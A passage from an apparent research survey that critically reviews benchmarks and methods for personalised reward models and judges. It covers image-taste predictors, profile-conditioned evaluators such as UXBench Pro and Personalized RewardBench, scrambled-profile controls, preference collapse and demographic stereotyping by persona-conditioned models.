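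Many of the predictor's mistakes are on pairs of images that the user rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than one step on the scale (the gap between "fair" and "good", for example), accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

They also tested whether people like images made with the predictor's help. A language model wrote variations of a prompt, a generator drew them, and the predictor chose the best one for a particular user as the starting point for the next round. Six users from the training data then compared the results without knowing how they were made. Images optimised for the user scored 1065 on the Elo scale, compared with 1038 for images optimised for another user and 1016 for images from the original prompt.

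Nearly half of the 49-point improvement therefore came from changes that suited another user just as well. The remaining 27 points mean that a user would prefer their own version to another user's about 54% of the time. Taste seems to have had some influence, but six people are too few to show how much it would matter for others.

### Pairs that two users order oppositely

An evaluator's overall accuracy reflects how well it predicts both what everyone likes and what one person likes. To measure the second separately, Maerten and colleagues looked only at pairs of images that different users had ranked in opposite orders.

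Suppose Anna prefers image 1 and Ben prefers image 2. An average-user score gives each image one number, s(1) and s(2), regardless of the user. Whichever number is higher, the score is right about one of them and wrong about the other. In a tie, a coin toss would be right about each of them half the time. So over n such disagreements, the score gets n of the 2n choices right on average, or 50%. Better training can't raise this figure, because the score can't rank the images differently for Anna and Ben.

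PAMELA does have the means, and its results were:

| Users | Choices tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 71,700 | 61.44% |
| New | 13,000 | 55.23% |

With matched choices like Anna's and Ben's, an evaluator can be right about both people, one of them or neither. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + (share of disagreements with both right − share with both wrong) / 2

For known users, the predictor was therefore right about both people more often than wrong about both, by about 23 percentage points. For new users, the margin was about 10 points. The predictor captures something of the tastes of people whose earlier ratings it has learned from, but much less of the taste of someone who has rated 15 images.

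The 50% baseline is exact only if the test matches every choice with an opposite one. Suppose three people prefer image 1 and one prefers image 2. If the test counts each person's choice once, an average-user score that follows the majority gets three out of four right, or 75%. If the test instead pairs the one dissenter with each of the other three people, it counts six choices and the score gets three right, or 50%. Maerten and colleagues argue for the 50% but don't report the accuracy of an average-user score on these pairs. If their selection left some majorities in place, the true baseline could be above 50%, which would matter most for the 55.23%. Running HPSv3 on the same pairs would show whether it is.

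Noise, by contrast, makes the predictor look worse than it is. Some of the disagreements in the test will be due to chance, and no evaluator can do better than 50% on those. If they made up half of the test, the 61.44% would imply an accuracy of about 73% on real differences in taste, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 73% is about 61.5%. The actual share is unknown, but repeat ratings by the same people would allow an estimate.

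In many pairs, the two images also seem to come from different prompts. The predictor can then do well by learning that Anna likes plants and Ben likes cars. Those preferences are real, but knowing them wouldn't help with the more common problem of choosing among four pictures of the same car.

### Liking a picture and being likely to post it

Collecting hundreds of ratings from each person is slow, so simulated users are appealing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both real and simulated users in *PIPBench*, a benchmark that gives an image generator a short prompt and a few images a user liked in the past, then tests whether the result suits that user's taste. They used psychological and demographic profiles both to collect data from real people and to create simulated users on a larger scale, and found that existing methods of personalising images have key limitations. Because it includes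 both kinds of user, the benchmark could also show whether methods that please simulated users also please real people. The PreferThinker results give some reason to doubt that they do.

In *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, Abdal, Burgess and colleagues (2026) propose a test that a generator passes if people can't distinguish its output from something that a given person "might plausibly create or share". They tried the test with simulated people, each with a job, a home town, interests and a gallery of generated social media pictures.

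Twenty annotators gave about 6,000 ratings from 0 to 5 for how well new images fitted these people. The request might be for "a preferred outdoor spot", for instance. The average ratings were:

| What the generator's prompt was based on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.64 |
| The request and the person's demographics | 2.51 |
| The request and all captions from the gallery, rewritten by a language model | 2.69 |
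| The request and details that the researchers' own method selected from the gallery | 3.34 |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W of 0.65 for new images and 0.56 for edited ones, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Abdal and colleagues also built an automatic score that uses only the prompt's text, measuring how close it is to the person's description and captions. This score had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings.

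These results are weak evidence of whether anyone likes the images, because the pictures people make or post can differ from the ones they like to look at. For example, someone who posts quick phone pictures of their lunch might share another badly lit one, but they may not enjoy looking at it. The same person might love the large seascape on their living-room wall, though they would never have painted it. Fitting a person's habits is the right goal for a tool that drafts posts in their name, but not for one that picks a picture for their wall. The text checklists learned from people's own reviews and posts have the same limitation.

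A stranger can look through a gallery and judge whether a new picture belongs there, which helps to explain the good agreement, but only the user can decide whether they like it. The users in this study were invented, so they could not be asked, and they had no genuine posts for annotators to distinguish from the generated ones. The annotators were in effect rating how much each picture resembled a gallery. This favours the researchers' method, which puts details from the gallery's captions into the prompt.

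### Stated criteria for video, sound and 3D

For outputs other than text and still images, a user can still state a criterion in words. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark and an evaluator for this purpose. Each of the benchmark's 3,725 items has a request, two outputs, a written criterion and the output that is better by that criterion. The evaluator reads the criterion along with the request and gives each output a score:

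s(request, output, criterion)

Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs each with a criterion that GPT-4o wrote to favour one of the outputs.

The table gives the share of correct choices, leaving out items where the outputs tied:

| What the evaluator judged | Omni-Reward | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 86% | 87% |
| Text answers about an image | 73% | 76% |
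| Text answers about a video | 79% | 77% |
| Text answers about a sound | 75% | 71% |
| Generated images | 67% | 70% |
| Edited images | 66% | 74% |
| Generated video | 73% | 73% |
| Generated audio | 66% | 53% |
| Generated 3D objects | 78% | 78% |

Both evaluators are best at judging text. Omni-Reward did better than GPT-4o on generated audio even though its training data had no audio, but it was still wrong about a third of the time. The clips were sounds generated from descriptions, so this error rate doesn't cover spoken answers. As with the agreement rates in different modalities, some of the variation between rows may come from how similar the two outputs were.

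It isn't clear that the evaluator follows the criterion when it judges images. Jin and colleagues trained another version without the 69,000 pairs that had criteria, and tested both versions with ties included. Without those pairs, accuracy dropped from 75% to 55% for text answers, but stayed at about 59% for generated images and at 64% for generated audio. The most accurate evaluator of generated images was HPSv2 (74%), an older model trained to predict what people in general prefer.

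One explanation is that the criterion often favours the image most people would choose anyway, so an evaluator can ignore it and still do well. One could test this by giving the evaluator the same two images with opposite criteria, as Jia and colleagues did with text, and seeing whether its choice changes.

The benchmark doesn't measure personal taste either. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and chose the better outputs, and they dropped 15% of items because they disagreed about the answer. Dropping those items is reasonable when testing whether an evaluator can apply a criterion, but it removes many of the cases where people using the same criterion would choose differently.

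Evaluators can learn individual tastes in text from PRISM and Arena, and in images from PAMELA, PIGBench and Pick-a-Pic. None of the evaluators described here learned from individual users' histories with generated video, audio or 3D objects. The ratings from Broukhim and colleagues' listeners provide a little data on speech, but both answers in each pair had the same voice. A predictor trained on those ratings could therefore learn who likes short answers but not who prefers a deeper or faster voice.

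## Profile-conditioned scores compared with average-user scores

An evaluator that reads a user's profile is slower and needs personal data, so to justify its use it should predict users' choices clearly better than an average-user score does. The results so far don't settle whether it does, partly because many of the comparisons changed more than the profile. For instance, P-GenRM beat a conventional reward model, but it also wrote out its reasoning and was trained differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the profile.

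### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest test is to have one judge score the same outputs with and without the profile, then compare both sets of verdicts with choices made by the people profiled. Those choices are essential because a profile can change a judge's verdicts without improving them. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), judge models rated search results while playing different personas. Most gave much the same ratings as a judge without a persona, and their agreement with human ratings didn't consistently improve.

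Even a real improvement might come from having more text in the prompt. Researchers check this with a *scrambled-profile control*, which gives the evaluator a different user's profile. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the profile doesn't matter. If accuracy falls, it is tempting to conclude that the evaluator knows something about individual users. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show why this can be wrong. They trained a language model to sort news articles into 15 categories after reading six articles from a user's history, then changed the history:

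| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |
| No history, hidden from the same model | 74.5% |
| No history, with a separate model trained without any | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 points, but a model given the right history scores only 2.3 points higher than one trained without histories. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore comes from misleading text. Random users mostly have articles on other topics, and a list of topic labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the gap between the right history and a random one. Removing the history from a model trained with histories also overstates the gain, at 4.8 points.

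A stricter control uses the profile of a similar user. *Less Is Personal* (2026) grades such swaps, from single records with matching content to whole profiles. In Romanova and colleagues' data, on users who weren't in the training set, the right history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. These figures come from sorting news rather than judging outputs, so they don't carry over directly. But a judge comparing two answers about Python could be misled in the same way by the profile of someone who only asks about gardening.

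The average-user score used for comparison should also be good. Gârbacea and colleagues' networks beat a predictor that gives every Arena user the same mean ratings, which is easier than beating a well-trained reward model. The average-user score's accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. On pairs that users order oppositely, such as those on which PAMELA scored 61% for known users, an average-user score can't do better than 50%. Such pairs are useful for detecting differences in taste, but they exaggerate how often those differences matter.

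### A profile built from usage logs

*UXBench Pro* meets more of these conditions than most studies. Researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University took 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant, whose users had agreed to this use of their data. The requests cover 12 kinds of task, from office writing to emotional support, and 63% of them come with an earlier part of the conversation. Each request has a profile of the person who made it, called FACTORS after its seven parts:

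| Part | Main source | Example user |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Positive and negative reactions over 30 days | Critical |
| Age | Age band on the account | 31–50 |
| Consumption | Price of the user's phone, and other signs of wealth | High-end phone |
| Technology use | Prompts in 30 days, and rival AI apps installed | Heavy |
| Occupation | Life stage, from conversations and account data | Working age |
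| Region | City of residence | Major city |
| Schooling | Education data held by the platform | Degree |

A fixed template turns the seven codes into a short "persona card". The card for the example user describes a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who has a high-end phone, uses AI often, and "tends to be critical and dislike-prone when judging responses". It doesn't describe what kind of answer this person likes. It is mostly demographics, which added almost nothing to predictions on PRISM.

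The benchmark tests this on a separate set of 800 pairs of answers, called URM-Bench. The pairs come from real sessions in which a user either chose between two answers or asked for a new one. The researchers sorted them by why the preferred answer was better, with 200 pairs for each of four reasons. Their own evaluator is a version of Tencent's Hunyuan-3 that reads both answers together and returns the probability that one is better. They also tested 18 ordinary judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The first two columns of figures are the trained evaluator's pairwise accuracy:

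| Why the preferred answer was better | Without profile | With profile | Average change for all 19 evaluators (points) | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | −0.7 | 87.0% |
| It inferred the underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | −1.9 | 80.2% |
| It suited the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | +10.7 | 80.7% |
| It respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | +1.7 | 82.9% |
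| All pairs | 76.9% | 81.9% | +2.5 | 82.7% |

The profile helped all 19 evaluators judge style. Without it, the 18 ordinary judge models averaged 53.6% on the style pairs, and eight of them did no better than chance. The profile did not help evaluators recognise the user's state or needs. That makes sense, because signs that someone is in a hurry, or is really asking about something else, will appear in the conversation if they appear anywhere. Some judges did worse with the profile, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 11.5 points on inferring needs.

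The overall gain of 5 points depends on the mix of pairs. Each reason accounts for a quarter of the test by design, and style and long-term preference supply the whole gain. If each of those two reasons accounted for only 10% of real choices, the gain would be

0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 = 2 points

The comparison with the human annotators is weaker evidence for the value of a profile than it seems. The annotators seem to have seen only the conversation and the two answers, so their 82.7% is itself an average-user score. The best evaluator with a profile roughly matched them overall, but they judged style better than it did. This suggests that a careful reader could already find much of the profile's information in the conversation.

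How the evaluator compares answers also mattered more than the profile. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model scored 59.5% without a profile. The evaluator that reads both answers together, built on the same base model and trained on the same data, scored 76.9%, a gain of 17 points. Longer reasoning helped only one of the four judge models tested, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score without a profile by 5 points.

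The researchers checked that the content of the card matters. Replacing the card with a meaningless one changed accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas reversing all seven parts changed it by 7.3 points, and by 17.4 on style. Changing only the user's apparent expertise moved the style result by 11 points, while changing the region had almost no effect. Distinguishing experts from beginners may therefore explain much of the effect. However, a stricter test of technical proficiency on 258 pairs found no significant effect. A reversed profile is also easier to detect than a random user's profile because it is wrong in every respect.

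The preference labels may also be unreliable. The evaluator was trained on regenerated answers, assuming that the later answer satisfied the user better. Someone who asks for another answer probably disliked the first one, but they may not like the second any better. Some of the 800 test pairs also came from regenerations, so their labels may have the same error.

### When only the assistant knows the user

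An assistant can use a profile too, and *UXBench Pro* varies the two uses separately. Seven assistants answered all 1,000 requests with the persona card and without it. The evaluator then compared each personalised answer with the unpersonalised one, again with the card and without it. Because the answers stay fixed, any change in the verdict must come from what the evaluator knows:

| What the evaluator read about the user | Unpersonalised answer chosen |
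|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| Another user's profile | about 59% |
| The user's own profile | 54.8% |

The paper reports the middle figure indirectly, as the finding that a scrambled profile removes 57% of the shift. The whole shift is 7.7 points. About 3.3 of those come from giving the evaluator any profile at all, and about 4.4 depend on its being the right one. This control is less vulnerable to the problem with the news articles, since the cards don't list topics. (It isn't immune. A student's card would still look odd beside a question about pensions.)

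Personalisation therefore scores lower when the evaluator ignores the user than when it has the user's profile. A company that tested a personalised assistant only with average-user scores might drop a feature that some of its customers would like. But the unpersonalised answer still wins when the evaluator has the true profile. Although the profile improved the evaluator's judgment of style, the evaluator mostly rated the assistants' use of that profile as poor.

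Length may explain part of this. Six of the seven assistants systematically wrote shorter answers when they had a card. They seem to have treated personalising an answer as a reason to shorten it, whoever the user was. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often the evaluator chose them (a correlation of 0.96). GPT-5.5, the exception, was also the only assistant whose personalised answers won in every group of users, although it ranked sixth of the seven overall.

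But the evaluator may just favour long answers. Wordiness is among the most common complaints in the benchmark, so this bias would be a serious fault. The experiment can't rule it out because no user saw the personalised answers. On URM-Bench, the evaluator correctly predicts users' choices between ordinary answers about four times in five, but it may be less reliable when one answer was written to fit the card the evaluator is given. An assistant could win by echoing the card in ways the user would find irrelevant or annoying.

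### Which users seem to benefit

The average hides large differences between users. When the evaluator had the true profile, it chose the personalised answer this often:

| User's feedback habit | Meaning | Personalised answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | At least five reactions in 30 days, mixed | 62.8% |
| Critical | Mostly negative reactions | 61.3% |
| Lenient | Mostly positive reactions | 43.9% |
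| Silent | Reactions to fewer than 1% of prompts, or none | 39.5% |
| Light | Occasional reactions | 38.1% |

Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the cases, which is why the overall figure is only 45.2%. If every group counted equally, the result would be close to even. A benchmark that samples people who like giving feedback would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from one that samples everybody.

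These may not be differences in taste, because feedback habits reflect both taste and leniency. Someone who often gives likes and someone who rarely does may still rank answers in the same order. It isn't obvious why a critical user should want more personalisation than a lenient one. Perhaps the assistant sees from the card that the user is demanding and writes a better answer that would suit anybody. We could test this by telling the assistants that every user is critical.

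Matching the profile to the user also matters more for expressive users, accounting for 66% of the effect, compared with 34% for silent users. Silent users, by definition, hardly ever react to answers or ask for new ones, so the evaluator had few examples of what they like.

The evaluator chose the personalised answer most often at the start of a conversation:

| Earlier turns in the conversation | Personalised answer chosen |
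|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| One | 42.7% |
| Two or three | 41.5% |
| Four or more | 39.6% |

By the fourth turn, a beginner has probably revealed their level, so the card adds little beyond the risk of a wrong guess. The same decline appears in every group of users, but it may be partly because longer conversations involve different requests. Cutting the same conversations short at different points would be a better test. Even at the start of a conversation, the personalised answers only tied.

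The type of request matters less than the type of user. Personalised answers did best on current affairs (50.9%) and worst on law (37.8%). The difference between work and everyday life was only 4 points, compared with 25 points between the feedback groups.

The researchers drew all 1,000 cases from 71,221 sessions with negative feedback, keeping those in which the original answer seemed poor. Wordiness and bad formatting account for 35% of the failures, and factual errors for only 7%. A profile that helps with style will therefore look more useful in these cases than it would in ordinary conversations. Tencent also used an evaluator built on its own Hunyuan-3 to compare that model with rivals. Hunyuan-3 came third of seven, which shows no obvious favouritism, but an independent evaluator would make the ranking more convincing.

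### Pairs designed to differ only in personal fit

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to remove general quality from the comparison. (This is a different benchmark from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, the selection of real choices used to test P-GenRM.) Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with some of the user's earlier posts and a checklist of what that user wants the answer to cover.

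Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question. It saw the same question and the same posts both times, but the instructions for one answer were to cover the items on the checklist, and the instructions for the other were to avoid them. Human annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and these are the ranges of average ratings across the three subjects:

| Quality | Answers that follow the checklist | Answers that avoid it |
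|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevant | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpful | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fits the user's checklist | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers in each pair differ far more in personal fit than in anything else, but the preferred answers also score 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on every measure of general quality. An evaluator can therefore choose the right answer quite often without knowing anything about the user.

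Without a profile, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate evaluator, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. I don't think this follows, because an evaluator can't personalise anything without information about the user. The accuracies instead show that an average-user score is enough to judge most of these pairs correctly.

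Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal checklists partly overlap with common sense. In one of their paper's examples, a student who is bored with their PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation, and the rejected one talks about changing the direction of the research. "Communication with supervisor" is on this student's personal checklist, but anyone who asked that question would want the answer to cover it.

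To measure taste alone, the benchmark would need a second user for each pair of answers, with a checklist that favours the other answer. That would fix the baseline at 50%. With only one user per question, the baseline is unknown. Classifiers that looked only at style, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", already reached 61% to 65%.

When Gemini 3 Flash was given the true checklist, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The pairs are therefore consistent with their labels, as expected, since the same checklist produced both. No user chose between the answers, so this result doesn't show that users would choose the same way.

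Real evaluators have to work from the user's earlier posts. Adding those posts to the prompt made reward models less accurate than they were without a profile. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model, called a planner, to predict the checklist from the posts. With the predicted checklist, the reward models recovered their earlier accuracy and often exceeded it. PREF's personal checklist uses the same idea, and both seem to help because a judge given only someone's past questions about ethnomusicology would still have to infer what that person wants before choosing between two answers.

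Reward models trained to use a profile gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues tested five methods on three subjects with each of two base models. Adding the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was often more accurate than the larger one without a profile. A plain Bradley–Terry reward model built on the smaller model, without a profile, reached 71% accuracy on two of the subjects, higher than any of the larger model's 15 results with a profile.

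### Whether benchmark scores predict better answers

A developer might use a reward model to pick the best of several drafts, or to train an assistant. Ma and colleagues tested whether their benchmark identifies the reward models that are good at this. In one experiment a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the other, the reward model guided further training of the small model. A judge model with the true checklists then scored the resulting answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's ranking of the reward models and their ranking in use:

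| Benchmark | Picking from 16 answers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Arena choices | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM choices | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The correlations between benchmark scores and performance in use are low and rest on only six reward models, so they give weak support to Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six items, a correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy reflect the number of questions and don't make up for the small number of models.

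The benchmark's prediction failed badly for one of the six models, InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark and scored close to chance in one subject, but came second in both practical tests. The benchmark did rank the best of the six first, so it does much better on measures that give extra weight to the top of the list. The practical tests also used the benchmark's own questions and checklists, which gives the benchmark an advantage over the two alternatives.

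### Requests that name the preferred style

An evaluator may fail to use a profile because the profile is uninformative, or because the evaluator can't adapt its standards even when it knows what the user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test for the second problem by putting the preference in the request. Each of their 1,097 cases has four answers in different styles, and language models wrote a request to fit each answer. In one case, one answer defines armed robbery in terse, formal language for someone who wants a precise legal definition, and another explains it casually and at length for a safety workshop with teenagers.

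No profile is involved, so the requests differ in task rather than taste. The design is still useful because each of the four answers is the right one for a different one of the four requests. An evaluator that ranked the answers in the same order for every request would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time. Zhou and Li also checked that answers to maths and coding problems were correct, so that correctness wouldn't decide those cases.

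They tested 24 evaluators:

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Even the best evaluator overlooked or misread an explicitly requested style in 30% of the pairs, so we can't expect much from evaluators when a profile only hints at a style. The last column gives the share of cases in which an evaluator ranked the four answers identically for three wordings of the same request. By that measure, the small reward model was far more consistent than a language model many times its size.

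The figures may somewhat understate how well evaluators perform, since language models wrote both the answers and the requests, and a generated request might not fit its answer perfectly. Zhou and Li haven't tested whether a high score leads to better answers in use. Jia and colleagues' specially trained model followed written criteria about 95% of the time on their own test, so the failure isn't inevitable, although their criteria may have been easier to apply.

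### Personal scores tested on people's own choices

Neither of the last two benchmarks has real users' choices as its answer key. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use two datasets that do, PRISM and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. They split each person's score for an output into two parts:

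s(prompt, output, user) = shared score(prompt, output) + personal adjustment(prompt, output, user)

The evaluator learns both an average-user score and a personal adjustment from past choices. Removing the adjustment leaves the average-user score and changes nothing else, so comparing scores with and without it isolates the adjustment's effect.

On Community Alignment, learning the shared score made the evaluator 3 points more accurate than the reward model it was based on. Deleting the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit, because the 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each, and even those with at least 250 did not gain from them. For new users, an adjustment based on five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse. On both datasets, scoring a person's choices with somebody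 else's adjustment worked about as well as using their own.

The 3 points come from learning what this population likes in general. If Eldagla and colleagues had compared their full evaluator only with the original reward model, those points would have looked like a benefit of personalisation.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. With simulated users who had built-in preferences, a user's own scores beat another user's by 40 points. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method treats taste as a weighted sum of the numbers that a reward model uses to represent an answer. Real preferences may not fit that form, or may be weaker than the planted ones, so the result doesn't prove that the users had the same taste. It agrees with Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, where no kind of personal information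 added more than 0.13 points.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting flaw that casts doubt on some high scores. The code released with LoRe, an earlier personalised reward model, formatted preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so an evaluator could pick the preferred answer from the formatting alone. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

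PRISM may be a poor place to look for personal taste, because its models were told to answer in under 50 words. That leaves little room for the differences in style that the profile helped with in Tencent's data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original study, so it does not rely only on their old choices. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everybody's PRISM ratings together, another had also learned an adjustment for each participant, the third was a generic model, and the fourth was given a description of the participant in its prompt.

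Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. But the model adjusted to each participant's own earlier ratings was only marginally better than the one trained on everybody's ratings. Some people's tastes may have changed in two years, which would weaken the adjustments. This test used personalised answers rather than personalised scores, but it also compared individual ratings with pooled ones, and the users themselves judged the results.

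Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile, and judge the models in the same experiment. The simulated participants put the four models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but reproducing a pooled ranking doesn't require knowing about individual participants. On individual judgments, the simulated participants agreed with the people they were playing much less than those people agreed with themselves.

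## Where conditioning on a profile goes wrong

When GPT-4o role-played PRISM participants and misjudged what they would like, it may have made too little use of their profiles, or the profiles may have contained too little information to predict their preferences. Better training might fix the first problem, but no improvement to the evaluator would fix the second.

### Falling back on what most people like

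An evaluator given a profile saying that someone likes climbing rather than yoga can still predict that they would enjoy a yoga class, because most people in its training data would. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) calls this *group preference collapse* and measures it in multimodal models that answer questions about users, such as whether a particular person would like what a picture shows. This task differs somewhat from scoring AI outputs, but both require applying a person's preferences. The dataset covers 50 people with known preferences in five areas, including fashion and travel.

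The measure uses only yes-or-no questions about things the user doesn't prefer:

collapse = wrong acceptances of something more popular than the user's own preference / all such questions

Popularity is the number of users who have a preference. For the climber, wrongly accepting yoga counts as collapse if yoga has more fans than climbing. Some of the results were:

| Model | Collapse without training | After ordinary fine-tuning | With PrefMoE |
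|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 62% | 34% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65% | 65% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 50% | 40% | 11% |

The models in the first two columns had the user's preferences in their prompts, so missing information can't explain their scores. But the measure mixes a bias towards popular things with a general tendency to answer yes. One fine-tuned model scored 79% when the prompt also included ten turns of conversation, so at least 79% of the questions were about something more popular than the user's own preference. A model that answered at random would therefore score at least 39%, which is worse than the fine-tuned LLaVA. To isolate the bias towards popularity, we would need to compare how often models wrongly accept more popular things and less popular things.

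PrefMoE, the proposed remedy, represents a user's preferences in each area as

shared average + personal offset

During training, the method gives more weight to rare preferences and adds imaginary users who combine real users' preferences in new ways. It also discourages overlap between the offsets for different areas. Another component selects the parts of the user's profile relevant to the current question. Adding the imaginary users cut LLaVA's collapse from 33% to 23%, and separating the areas cut it to 15%.

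Accuracy on preference questions rose from 44% with ordinary fine-tuning to 67%, but it remained lower for users with rare preferences. Accuracy rose from 28% to 53% for rare preferences and from 50% to 73% for common ones, so the gap shrank only from 22 points to 20. The same 50 people appear in both the training and test data, so the results don't show whether the remedy works for new users.

With no relevant information about a user, an evaluator should predict the popular choice, because that is its best guess. It goes wrong when it makes the same prediction even though the user's profile suggests a different choice.

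### Profiles that have no bearing on the choice

Often a user's profile gives no reason to prefer one response over another. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), an assistant has stored that a user likes a lively home full of guests, and the user then asks for gift ideas for a moody cat.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) called the problem *persona sparsity*. The study gave judge models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person would choose or had given. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on opinion surveys, but only 59% on people's reactions to upsetting news articles. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but one option there openly reflected something in the profile, so the task tested reading comprehension more than knowledge of taste.

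Given the same profiles, GPT-4 answered 62% of 300 survey questions correctly, and the majority vote of three crowd workers was correct on 63%. This suggests that the profiles, rather than the judge, limited accuracy.

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to have the judge rate its own certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only verdicts of at least about 80. For GPT-4, this gave:

| Data | Share of verdicts that were certain | Accuracy when certain | Accuracy otherwise |
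|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| Opinion surveys | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Reactions to news | 1% (4 cases) | 100% | 59% |

Verdicts that a model is certain about are more accurate than the rest, but they cover fewer than one in five cases. The results also vary by model. GPT-3.5 was certain about nearly all the survey questions and no more accurate on those than on the rest, while Command R+ was certain about 2 of 3,015.

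On PRISM, GPT-4's certainty may have little to do with the information it has about the person. When Dong and colleagues reduced the profile to its least important feature, GPT-4's overall accuracy stayed at 73%, and it was still right in 88% of the cases where it was certain. It was probably certain when one answer was better for almost anybody. The survey results were more encouraging. With the reduced profile, GPT-4 was certain in only 10 cases instead of 480, so its certainty there did reflect how much information it had about the person.

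Asking the evaluator how certain it is makes sense, provided that it falls back on an average-user score when its certainty is low. Developers can use the reported certainty to identify profiles that are too thin to use, but it can't add the missing information.

### Demographic profiles and stereotypes

Demographic traits are easy to collect but reveal little about individuals. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that such variables explain only a small share of the variation in subjective ratings. A judge might still use them to predict a group's average response.

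Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, first without a profile and then as a member of a stated group. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that people from that group had given:

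similarity = 1 − (average distance that probability must move to match the group) / 4

The distance is in steps on the five-point scale, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends.

Twelve of the models had been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Without a profile, all twelve matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones. Telling them to answer as a Black annotator made them match Black annotators less closely, especially for offensiveness. Similarity there fell by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one step away from Black annotators' ratings.

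The instruction shifted ratings by amounts that had little to do with the groups' actual views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts were:

| Rating and group | Group's actual difference from the average annotator | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

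The models overstated the real differences for Black and White annotators by about half, showed a difference for women where there was almost none, and moved in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. The match with Black annotators probably got worse because the models already rated the comments about as offensive as Black annotators did, or more so. Overstating the difference alone would not make the match worse. A judge that started at the overall average and moved up by 0.080 would end 0.028 from Black annotators' average, closer than the 0.052 it started from.

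Models without instruction training improved for every group when given a profile, so the harm isn't inevitable. However, each text had only about six ratings, so the comparison groups are small. The study also used ratings of human writing, and the size of the effect may differ when people choose between AI outputs.

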